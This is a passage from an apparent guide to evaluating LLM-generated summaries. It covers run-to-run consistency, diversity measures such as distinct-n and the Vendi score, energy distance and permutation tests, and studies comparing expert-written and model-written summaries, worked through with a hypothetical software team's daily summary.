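Busy days may produce less consistent summaries because they give the model more to summarise. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that summarise their own earlier work when it becomes too long to keep in full. They had four models summarise inputs of different lengths ten times each. Mean pairwise similarity was lower for the longest inputs (about 96,000 tokens) than for the shortest (about 4,000) in every model. For gpt-oss-120B, it fell from 0.83 to 0.62. The decline was uneven, and some middle lengths had higher similarity than shorter ones.

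Cim and colleagues recommend summarising long inputs in blocks of about 4,000 tokens and joining the results. This seems to conflict with the finding that processing customer feedback in ten batches made the themes less stable. The last step may explain the difference. Joining summaries keeps all of them, while merging them into one short list makes the model choose again what to include. The model also has to make that choice for a daily summary with room for five units, so splitting the day into blocks may not make the summary more consistent.

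### Repeatable summaries can be bad

Consistent summaries can still be bad. A program that printed "Nothing to report" every day would have a churn of 0, and real models can have a similar problem. Bhatnagar and colleagues had each of three small models summarise 96 news, medical and legal documents 100 times each. They scored faithfulness with AlignScore, which automatically compares a summary with its source. In their detailed example of one news article, Llama had the highest stability coefficient for faithfulness (0.22, against 0.19 for Qwen and 0.01 for Gemma), largely because most of its summaries scored badly. Its average AlignScore was 0.12, and at least half of its summaries scored below 0.01, while Gemma averaged 0.48.

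All three coefficients are very low, and the researchers suspect that AlignScore itself needs investigation. Erratic scoring affects a stability coefficient, which is also a concern when a judge model gives the scores. The models had only three to four billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones, so the figures don't show how a commercial product would behave.

Making a model deterministic does not solve the problem either. If the software team chose settings that made the model always write M1, churn would fall to 0 and the team leader would never hear about the customer. Variation at least gives the evaluator a chance to discover that the model can include the customer. Whether variation between good summaries is welcome depends on what the reader needs.

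### What disagreement between runs can reveal

Runs that contradict each other cannot all be right, so disagreement can help to find invented content. Bagal and colleagues mention two methods that use this idea. SelfCheckGPT looks for statements that are inconsistent with other samples from the same model. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to detecting invented content in 2024, groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. A simple version uses the share of answers in each group:

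H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of runs whose answers have meaning c. H is 0 if all the answers have the same meaning and 1 if they split evenly between two meanings.

M2 says that the team has fixed the payment bug. Suppose the other three runs say that the bug is still there. The shares are then 1/4 and 3/4, and the entropy H is 0.81. The churn between M1 and M2 is 0 because both mention the bug, so entropy detects a contradiction that churn misses. Entropy doesn't show which statement is right, but the claim check has already found M2's to be false.

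The method detects only errors that vary between runs, because a mistake repeated in every run gives an H of 0. Low entropy therefore can't replace the claim check.

Summaries are also harder to compare than short answers to a question, because a summary can leave out a fact without contradicting it. Only M3 mentions the security review, but nothing in the other runs contradicts it. They include other details instead. An evaluator who treated every statement that appears in only one run as suspect would flag the review and, worse, M4's mention of the customer. It is safer to check every run for an answer to the same specific question, such as "Has the team fixed the bug?", and leave out the runs that don't contain one.

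For the same reason, a majority vote is a poor way to build a better summary from several runs. Four units appear in all the runs, and the office closure appears in two. These five most frequent units are the ones in M1, so the resulting summary would leave out the customer.

Disagreement can also point to a gap in the source. Siebers and Frantz had DeepSeek answer their 44 questions eight times. Answers to descriptive questions, such as which data a researcher used, had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for questions that asked for reasons. The least consistent answers were about why the researcher had not used something, which papers often leave vague. Siebers and Frantz suggest that this inconsistency may reflect real ambiguity in the text. However, they studied only one paper, and some of the lower similarity could come from wording, because open questions allow more ways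 to phrase the same answer.

The team's messages have this kind of gap, because nobody says why the release is late. If one summary attributes the delay to the payment bug, another to the database move, and a third gives no reason, the evaluator should check the messages before attributing the differences to the model's randomness. The best fix may be to tell the model in the prompt to give a reason only when a message states one.

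## Measure diversity and decide which kind is wanted

The software team's three experts differ more from one another (mean churn 0.40) than the model's runs do (0.17). Whether the model should vary more depends on which texts the evaluator is comparing and what the reader will do with them.

### Four kinds of diversity

| What varies | Usually wanted in a daily summary? | When that changes |
|---|---|---|
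| Viewpoints within one summary | Yes, if people in the source disagree | The team has since settled the matter |
| Runs of one model on one source | No | The user asks for alternatives |
| Writers or models on one source | Informative, but not a goal | Somebody wants a second opinion |
| Summaries of different days | Yes, as far as the days differ | Two days really were alike |

The team leader reads one summary a day, so variation between runs mostly means that chance decides what they find out. If they ask for three drafts of a message to the unhappy customer, the drafts need to differ noticeably to be useful. Differences between experts show how much room the task leaves for judgement, and there is no need to increase them. A second model is worth consulting only if its output includes things that the first model's output leaves out.

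These kinds of diversity can change independently. A higher temperature may make the texts from a model's runs less alike, even though each text still covers only one side of an argument. Anyone who reports a diversity score should therefore say which set of texts it measures.

### Counting different words

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The release is postponed" and "We are shipping later than planned" report the same news, but their ten words are all different, so distinct-1 is 1, the highest possible value. "The release is postponed" and "The budget is approved" report two events but share "the" and "is", so only six of their eight words are different and distinct-1 is 0.75.

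*Self-BLEU* scores each text in the set against the others with BLEU and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity. It has the same weakness with paraphrases.

Length distorts both measures. Longer texts repeat common words more often, which lowers distinct-n. A 50-word summary with 40 different words scores 0.80, and a 200-word summary with 110 different words scores 0.55. The number of texts also affects distinct-n. Three copies of a sentence without repeated words score 1/3, and ten copies score 1/10. Self-BLEU includes BLEU's penalty for short texts, so a set of mixed lengths can look more diverse than it is. Both measures are fair only for comparing sets with the same number of texts and similar lengths.

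*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tests whether such measures track meaning. For each of three tasks (ending a story, replying to a comment and completing a three-word prompt), crowd workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content, then chose one and rephrased it five times. In one rephrased set, all five answers to a question about what somebody had missed in the first 20 minutes meant "not much". A good measure should score the rephrased sets lower.

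Distinct-n correlated weakly to moderately with the real difference in content (0.33 to 0.57, depending on the task). The best embedding-based measure reached 0.59 to 0.77, and ratings by other crowd workers reached 0.63 to 0.85. Distinct-n was much better at detecting changes in a model's temperature (0.76 to 0.91), so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording. They based that conclusion on models from 2020 and earlier, and it may not hold for current ones. The weakness of distinct-n comes from its formula, so it applies to newer models too.

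They left out summarisation because diversity is not necessarily desirable there. That reasoning is sensible for repeated runs, but less so for the viewpoints in a summary or for summaries of different days.

### Comparing meanings

*Mean embedding distance* is one minus the mean pairwise similarity from the previous section. It is low for many paraphrases, but it differs little between a fairly diverse set and a very diverse one. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that average distance levels off as the number of different items grows. In a large set split evenly between two completely different texts, two random picks differ half the time, so the average distance is 0.5. Doubling the number of different texts to four raises it to 0.75, and doubling again to eight raises it only to 0.875.

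The *Vendi score* avoids this by estimating how many different texts the set effectively contains. In the same three cases it is 2, 4 and 8. For n texts, the evaluator puts all the pairwise similarities in a table K, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself, divides the table by n and calculates its eigenvalues:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1 and describe how the set's content spreads over independent directions. If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If the texts have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n, so the score is n.

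*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far, covering 21 measures that use embeddings. Su and colleagues built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how unrelated the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as a network, had the highest average correlation with the correct order, 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean embedding distance did worse than both on all three kinds of difference, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

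A team with three or four summaries a day should apply this advice cautiously, because the study did not test texts longer than a sentence and its results for mean distance varied with the embedding model. Since an embedding condenses the whole text into one list of numbers, changing one sentence will probably alter that list less in a long summary than in a short one.

### The Vendi scores of the team's summaries

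The Vendi score works with any suitable similarity measure, so the evaluator can use the overlap of content units instead of embeddings. Any two of the team's expert summaries have an overlap of 0.60. One eigenvalue is then (1 + 2 × 0.60)/3 = 0.733, and the other two are each (1 − 0.60)/3 = 0.133. The sum in the formula is 0.765, so the Vendi score is e^0.765 = 2.15. This means the three expert summaries are about as diverse as two texts with no content in common.

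The highest possible score equals the number of texts, so it would be unfair to compare three experts with four runs. There are four ways to pick three of the runs:

| Texts | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Experts A, B, C | 2.15 |
| M1, M2, M3 | 1.35 |
| M1, M2, M4 | 1.35 |
| M1, M3, M4 | 1.62 |
| M2, M3, M4 | 1.62 |
| Average for three runs | 1.49 |

Sets that contain both M1 and M2 score lower because those runs have the same five units. M2's false claim about the payment bug does not affect the score.

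Longer summaries may also score lower on diversity only because they leave out less. If every summary had room for eight of the day's ten units, any two would share at least six, an overlap of at least 0.75. Three experts could then score no more than 1.76, however differently they chose.

The usual Vendi score also gives little weight to rare texts. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the *order*. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and high orders to duplicates. For all four runs together, the score is 2.05 at order 0.5, 1.58 at the usual order of 1, and 1.14 at infinite order. Somebody still has to look at the units to find out that the rare item is the customer who threatens to leave.

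### Comparing the same day with different days

A summariser that writes nearly the same text every evening looks just like a reliable one if the evaluator only compares runs on a single day. To tell them apart, the evaluator also needs summaries of other days.

A simple test takes ten or more days with several runs each. The evaluator removes dates and names of weekdays, which would make even a fixed text look different each day, and calculates two averages. One is the embedding distance between runs on the same day, and the other is the distance between summaries of different days. The figures below are invented:

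| Summariser | Same day | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| Writes nearly the same text every day | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Follows the day's events | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Varies as much by chance as by day | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Only the middle row shows what a reader wants, a small distance between summaries of the same day and a much larger one between summaries of different days. An evaluator needs both columns, because they would choose the useless summariser from the same-day column alone and could not tell the useful summariser from the erratic one using only the between-day column.

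The Vendi score can express the same comparison. Friedman and Dieng show that when groups of equal size have nothing in common, the whole collection's score is the number of groups times the geometric mean of their scores. Ten entirely different days with a score of 1.49 each would give 14.9. Real days share people and projects, so the total should be lower, but a total near 1.49 would mean the summaries hardly depend on the day.

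How much the summaries should differ from day to day depends on how much the days themselves differed. Expert summaries of the same dates give the best standard. If the average distance between days is 0.50 for the experts' summaries and 0.20 for the model's, the model is probably leaving out what made each day different. If both are 0.20, the team may have had a quiet fortnight.

### How alike are models' answers to open questions?

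The choice of comparison is also central to a dispute about whether language models all give much the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

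In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that random pairs mostly answer different requests, so any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs only as a reference for the scale. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues paired original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas.

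Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Some of it is still unexplained, because pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time involved a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and people have long compared time to a river. Neither study has human answers to the same requests, so neither can show that models are less varied than people.

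*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and found that they produced significantly less diverse output than human writers. Larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family. Each model answers 1,100 prompts ten times, and a classifier groups roughly equivalent answers, according to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025). The diversity score is the number of groups. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs of answers they had labelled by hand, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

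The benchmark also has a usefulness score, which suits a reader who asks for alternatives. An answer that repeats an earlier one scores zero, and a new one is scored on its quality. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) gives the discount for the user's patience as 0.8, so each position in the list counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. If the team leader asked for four versions and got M1 to M4 in that order, M1 would count fully, M2 would score zero because it repeats M1's content, and M3 and M4 would have weights of 0.64 and 0.51. M4, the only version that includes the customer, would have the lowest weight because it comes last.

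Users who want alternatives can ask for them in the same session, since Zhang and colleagues report that models gave more varied answers when they could see their earlier ones and had to produce another. Measuring consistency requires the opposite set-up, with a new session for every run.

Rewording the request also increases diversity, but embedding scores may overstate the gain. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the number of independent directions covered by the pooled answers' embeddings from 43.7 to 120.2, on a measure closely related to the Vendi score. When a language model sorted the answers by main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Many more of the new answers fitted no category, which also made the sorting harder. An evaluator who saw only the embedding score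 might think the user had nearly three times as many ideas to choose from.

All this evidence comes from creative and other open-ended requests. A daily summary has to follow its source, so similar summaries from different models can indicate that they are all accurate. Similarity is a problem when several models leave out the same important event, because their agreement then looks like confirmation that the summaries are complete.

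### Keeping disagreement visible

Suppose a designer on the team wants to drop a security question from the login page and a security engineer wants to keep it. "There was a dispute over the login page" gets the same tick for mentioning the dispute as a sentence that gives both positions. To measure viewpoint coverage, the evaluator lists the positions in the source and counts how many the summary reports. The sentence with both positions scores two out of two. The vague sentence scores zero, and so do the model's four runs, which don't mention the dispute.

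Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried to stop models from smoothing over such differences. They used reviews from the film website Rotten Tomatoes, where about 40% of films had critics who openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model records each critic's view of each aspect as positive or negative.
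2. A program finds the overall description that disagrees least with all the critics taken together, and averages when several descriptions tie.
3. A language model puts the result into words, without deciding which opinions to keep.

A judge model scored how clearly the summaries showed disagreement, on a scale from 1 to 10. Summaries by the small model LLaMA-3B scored 1.2 when the model combined the reviews while writing and 6.4 when the opinions were combined beforehand. The same change lowered GPT-5's score from 6.7 to 5.1. Separating the steps seems to help weak models much more than strong ones, so a team with a current commercial model should test whether this helps before adding the extra work.

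In the second step, a method that minimises total disagreement can still lose an objection. If four colleagues like the new login page and one objects, "the team likes it" contradicts only one person's view. For a small team, it seems safer to keep a list of who holds which view and let the writer use it.

It is easier for a model to acknowledge a dispute than to describe its sides. In *DebateQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,941 debatable questions, each with several partial answers that present one viewpoint each. They tested twelve models, mostly from 2024, on 1,000 of the questions. A judge model first judged whether each answer acknowledged the debate. Even the weakest model's answers did so at least 71% of the time, and GPT-4o's did at least 95% of the time. The second measure was how well a small language model could predict the text of each viewpoint after reading the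 answer, since that text should be easier to predict if the answer covers the viewpoint. The models differed widely on this second measure.

Much of that difference may be due to length. GPT-4o had the best coverage and averaged 434 tokens per answer, while the smallest model had the worst coverage and averaged 72. Ranking the twelve models by average length gives almost the same order as ranking them by coverage, with a correlation of 0.97. Length may not be the whole cause, since larger models may have more knowledge as well as longer answers. But a daily summary has a fixed length, so evaluators should compare viewpoint coverage only between summaries with the same length limit.

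More viewpoints are not always better. Xu and colleagues warn that readers may assume all the views in a list are equally valid. If the designer withdrew the proposal at 15:00, a summary that presents both sides as if the question were still open is out of date. If nine people agree and one doesn't, the summary should give the numbers or at least make the imbalance clear.

### Errors also raise diversity

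A model can raise its diversity score by writing nonsense. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested this with sets of four sentences about everyday situations, such as a couple walking a dog in a park. They shuffled the words in some sets and had a model write other sets that made no sense. The poor sets scored higher on average than the good ones on all twelve diversity measures. Shuffling all the words raised the diversity score based on Self-BLEU from about 80 to 97 out of 100. The Vendi score with embeddings rose only from 2.01 to 2.04 with shuffling, but it was 2.63 for the nonsensical sentences.

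True statements can have the same effect if they are the wrong ones to report. M1, M3 and M4 have a Vendi score of 1.62. Replacing M4 with a summary that covers the new colleague, the budget, the office closure, the security review and the thanks for weekend work raises the score to 2.16, slightly above the experts' 2.15. But M4 was the only run of the three that mentioned the unhappy customer.

Given these results, diversity is still a useful measure, but only among acceptable texts. Friedman and Dieng likewise say that the Vendi score needs a quality measure alongside it. The evaluator first removes summaries that fail the claim check or omit required content, then measures how much the remaining ones differ.

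People who rate diversity also need to separate it from quality. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that raters gave low diversity scores to sets of responses that were varied but poorly written. So they had raters judge the quality of one response first, and told them to ignore quality when rating the diversity of the set.

Filtering changes the result for the software team. All three experts meet the brief, so their score stays at 2.15. Only one of the model's runs, M4, reports the customer, so the model's Vendi score is 1, as it is for any single text. The evaluator should report this as one acceptable run out of four, because the score alone would suggest that the model had written the same good summary every time. A fair comparison with the experts needs three acceptable runs, which will take about twelve attempts if about one in four continues to pass.

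## Compare expert-written with model-written summaries

Diversity scores describe the experts and the model's runs separately. Two equally diverse groups can still report different events, so the evaluator also has to compare the two. Neither group can be assumed to be right, so if the experts mention something more often than the model does, the evaluator has to explain the difference, and the explanation may favour either group.

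### Inclusion rates

The simplest comparison uses the *inclusion rate* of each content unit, which is the share of a group's summaries that contain it.

| Content unit | Experts | Model runs | Model minus experts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Customer threatens to leave | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | −75 |
| 8. Dispute over the login page | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 | −67 |
| 4. New colleague | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | −33 |
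| 9. Security review | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | −8 |
| 1. Release postponed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 10. Thanks for weekend work | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 2. Payment bug | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | +33 |
| 5. Budget approved | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | +33 |
| 6. Office closed | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | +50 |
| 7. Database moved | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | +67 |

Every summary has five units, so anything the model reports more often takes the place of something else, and the differences add up to zero. The model's summaries seem to favor announcements and finished work, while the experts more often report what people want or are unhappy about. With only ten units and seven summaries, it is easy to see a pattern that isn't there, so the evaluator should treat this one as a guess to check on other days.

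Even the largest difference could be due to chance. Four of the seven summaries mention the customer, so three picked at random would all mention the customer 11% of the time (4 of 35 possible picks).

### Energy distance

*Energy distance* condenses the whole table into one number. It compares the distance between the groups with the distances inside each group:

E = 2 × D(experts, model) − D(experts, experts) − D(model, model)

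D is the average distance between two different summaries, here their churn. The twelve pairs of one expert and one run average 0.40. Pairs of experts also average 0.40, and pairs of runs 0.17, so:

E = 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 − 0.17 = 0.23

If the runs resembled additional experts, all three averages would be about the same and E would be close to 0. E could also be slightly negative by chance.

The model's summaries are as close to an expert's as the experts' are to one another, with an average distance of 0.40 in both cases, but the model's runs are much more alike, with an average distance of 0.17. If the runs simply clustered around the middle of the experts' choices, their average distance from an expert would be only about 0.28, halfway between 0.40 and 0.17. The actual distance of 0.40 means that the runs also lean towards different units than the experts do.

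Churn also differs greatly between the experts, which the average doesn't show. The runs have an average churn of 0.15 with expert A, 0.50 with B and 0.55 with C.

When all summaries have the same number of units, an energy distance based on churn depends only on the inclusion rates, and each unit contributes the square of the difference between its expert and model rates. The customer, the login dispute and the database move account for 71% of the total squared difference in the table. The evaluator can also compare wording by calculating a second energy distance from embeddings.

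Some programs also include each summary's distance to itself, which is always 0. This lowers the within-group averages and raises E from 0.23 to 0.41, so a report should state which version it uses.

### Testing the difference against chance

A *permutation test* shows how unusual an energy distance is. The evaluator recalculates E for each of the 35 ways to label three of the seven summaries "expert-written". The p-value is the share of these labelings that give an E at least as large as the E from the true labels.

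Three of the 35 possible groupings have an E at least as large as the real grouping's, so the p-value is 3/35, or 0.09. One is the real grouping itself. Another swaps A and M4, which have the same content. The third puts M4 with the experts and leaves M1, M2 and M3 in the other group. It has the largest E of all, 0.30, and separates the four summaries that mention the customer from the three that don't.

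With seven summaries, the p-value can't be lower than 1/35, or about 0.03, however different the groups are. Adding days helps more than adding runs. If the evaluator shuffles the labels separately within each day, two days allow 35 × 35 = 1,225 combinations. A low p-value from a single day also wouldn't be evidence about other days.

A control group makes the distance easier to interpret. *What Comes Next? Evaluating Uncertainty in Neural Text Generators Against Human Production Variability* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) compares human with model texts in translation, text simplification, storytelling and dialogue. It measures the distances among human texts, among model texts and between the two. Where there are enough human texts, it also splits them into two groups to measure how far apart two groups of people are. In storytelling, GPT-2 came close to this human control group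 but did not quite match it. The software team would need six experts to make two groups of three.

Compared with people, the models in the study varied too little in some tasks and too much in others. Ten translators put "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, while all ten of the model's translations used the same phrase. In dialogue and storytelling, the models varied more than people. These models are far older than current ones, so the pattern may have changed, but the results show why an evaluator needs to know how much people vary in the task at hand.

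One of the storytelling cases had a simpler explanation. The prompt asked all writers on an online forum to set their stories in the same fictional world. The writers could read each other's contributions, but the model could not, so its stories had less in common. The team's experts may also know things that are not in the messages, such as what A heard over lunch.

### MAUVE, HUSE and telling the groups apart

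Two other measures compare large collections of human and model texts. MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, converts the texts into embeddings, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how the human and model texts are distributed across them. A score of 1 means the two distributions are the same, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. The method usually needs thousands of texts, so it could suit a company with years of summaries but not a team that has only seven.

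HUSE, introduced by Hashimoto and colleagues in 2019, uses two numbers for each text, a human rating and the probability that the model would write it. A simple classifier uses only these numbers to predict whether a person or the model wrote the text. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. The probability helps expose a model that writes well but with little variety, because such a model gives many human texts a low probability. Evaluators can't use HUSE with commercial services that don't reveal these probabilities.

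Both measures can detect a difference without showing which group is better. A classifier could perfectly separate the experts' summaries from the model's because the team's experts write "Fri" and its model writes "Friday". In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, reviewers saw four summaries at a time and identified the one by a human specialist in 32 of 50 cases (64%), where guessing would average 25%. The clues they named included typos and grammatical errors. One reviewer correctly identified the specialist's summary but thought a GPT-4o summary might be more useful because it gave dose ranges.

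A small difference doesn't guarantee quality either. Giulianelli and colleagues found that a model's replies sometimes had about the right amount of variation but made little sense, such as a reply to a marriage proposal that discussed the strength of a plot.

### What models treat as important

Inclusion rates on one day may reflect that day's events. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for general preferences in what 13 models include. The researchers had each model summarise the same texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model with less room drops the least important content first. They listed questions that such texts usually answer, such as which treatment a medical trial tested, and measured how much of each answer remained at each length.

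Each model chose similar claims every time it ran. Across five runs, agreement on which individual claims to include was about 0.80 for medical trials and 0.75 for meeting transcripts and two kinds of scientific text, where 1 is perfect agreement. The low temperature of 0.3 probably made the choices more consistent.

The models' choices of what to include did not match expert opinion well. Eighteen experts rated how important each question was, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' choices. The best model reached 0.35, and a baseline that selected text at random reached 0.22. All three physicians gave a trial's statistical results the highest rating, 5, while the models' summaries gave them the equivalent of 2.5. For astrophysics papers, the models' summaries emphasised the broader context (equivalent to 4.6), which the experts rated at 2.4. Some experts said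 specialists would fill in the context themselves.

The correlations don't show that models choose almost at random. They come from the 200-word summaries, and the medical abstracts averaged only 290 words, so the models had little to leave out of those. The experts also disagreed with each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. They rated types of information in general, and those ratings may not match what they would include in a summary. The evaluator avoids this last problem by having experts write summaries of the same day and comparing inclusion rates.

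Asking the model what matters can't replace this comparison. In the study, the models' direct ratings of the questions correlated at no more than 0.56 with their own summaries. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the check is easy to repeat with a new one.

### Grammar and style

Differences in style are easier to measure than differences in content, because a program can count words and grammatical forms. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns even when instructed to edit as little as possible.

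Such habits can affect the content of a daily summary. If a model writes "Retention of the security question is under discussion" instead of "The security engineer wants to keep the security question", the team leader doesn't learn whom to talk to. Many chat models also tend to add a clause with an "-ing" verb. For example, "The team found a payment bug, delaying the release" presents the bug as the cause of the delay, which none of the messages supports.

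*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that model-written scientific text was denser and had more complex sentences than human-written text. It also contained fewer dates, partly because models often removed references when improving a human text. Daily summaries need dates, so it would be worth checking whether models omit them there too. Together, the measured features distinguished human from model texts only moderately well, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Differences that are clear across thousands of texts may therefore not be noticeable in a single text.

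An evaluator needs to know how much human writing varies to judge whether a stylistic difference is large. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore measures the difference between human and model texts relative to the usual difference between two consecutive passages of human text. The team could use the usual difference between one expert's old summaries as a similar baseline.

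It is also better to compare the experts with one model at a time, because an average over several models may not match any of them. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, and each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster in a two-dimensional plot, though such plots can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

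Some of these differences may not matter to a reader. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. This is a loss for a researcher who studies personality through language, but a team leader who reads a summary every morning may prefer a consistent style.

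### Blind comparisons in medicine

Medicine has the most direct comparisons of expert and model summaries. In the headache study, ten specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word answer to one clinical question, and three models answered the same ten questions. Each specialist then judged all four answers to each of five questions other than their own, without knowing who had written them. They scored correctness, completeness and conciseness by starting at 10 points and subtracting one for each flaw, and they rated usefulness directly.

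| | Specialists | Best model (Sonnet) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 0.947 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 0.130 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 1.0 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 0.057 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but ten questions are too few to reliably detect a real difference, and 0.8 points in usefulness would matter to a reader. The reviewers also ranked the specialist's text first in 26 of 50 cases, about twice as often as expected by chance. The specialists scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on all four criteria and higher than Llama 3.1 on all but correctness.

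The reviewers' comments help explain why they preferred the specialists' texts, which scored only slightly higher. They valued clinical judgement, a logical order and attempts to interpret the evidence instead of just listing it, none of which had its own score. One reviewer wrote that "the metrics only get you so far". Part of the specialists' lead may come from being able to read whole papers, because the models worked from abstracts and reviewers liked details that appear only in the full text. The model summaries also date from early 2025.

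Two studies from autumn 2026 favour model-written discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes one of them, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* by Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, which covered 1,294 hospital stays. For half the stays, GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary from the patient's record. For the other half, the researchers used the clinician's original summary. Twelve doctors assessed the summaries without knowing which were which. They would have approved 92% of the model's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

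The model's summaries also scored higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, although some contained incorrect information. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the model's summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians' scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information. Half of the patients had stayed three days or less, so the study is weaker evidence about complicated cases.

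*Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) reports that researchers at Stony Brook University in New York compared GPT-5.2's summaries of longer hospital stays with doctors' summaries for 60 cases. The researchers published their results in *Digital Medicine* in October. Physicians preferred the model's summaries 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them. But the estimated likelihood and severity of harm did not differ significantly between the two.

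The hospital studies may have come out differently from the headache study because of differences in the human texts. The headache specialists were experienced authors who knew that colleagues would judge their work, whereas the London clinicians had written their summaries during an ordinary working day. Better models are a less likely reason, and can't be the whole one, because GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o, which lost to the headache specialists on every criterion. The tasks also differ, so this explanation remains a guess. An evaluator should still record how much time the experts had. The software team could compare its model with both a careful expert summary and one that a busy colleague writes at the end of the day, because the second may be what the team would otherwise use.

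How model-written summaries compare with human-written ones also depends on the summary's purpose. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* tested summaries meant to include patients' values and personal circumstances as well as their illness. The human-written summaries were notably better, in both correctness and covering what mattered to the patient.

### Error, trade-off or taste

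Two questions, asked in order, help the evaluator classify a difference between the versions. First, does the source support what both versions state, and do both contain what the brief requires? If not, the difference is an *error*. If so, does either version let its reader learn or do something that the other doesn't? If each does, the difference is a *trade-off*. If neither does, it is a matter of *taste*. Trade-offs and matters of taste are the two kinds of what the sorting of complaints called matters of judgement.

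| Difference in the example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M2 states that the team has fixed the bug | Error | A message contradicts it |
| Three runs leave out the unhappy customer | Error | The brief requires it |
| The runs report the database move, while B and C report the login dispute | Trade-off | There is no room for everything, and each tells the reader something different |
| Every run reports the payment bug, while C reports the new colleague instead | Trade-off | C gives up news of a serious fault for news about staff |
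| "Postponed" or "later than planned" | Taste | The reader learns the same thing |

A small difference in wording between an expert's summary and a model's can be a serious error. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate". That one word could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

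A Dutch hospital study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found a trade-off between completeness and conciseness. Eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The model's summaries typically scored 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, and the physicians' scored the reverse. Correctness did not differ significantly, and both groups typically totaled 14 out of 15. An evaluator who looked only at the total would miss both the trade-off and a difference in trust. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's outright.

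### Can "taste" excuse weak work?

Anyone who wants to defend a poor summary can call its faults a matter of taste. This objection is serious because the evaluator usually knows which result the team or vendor wants.

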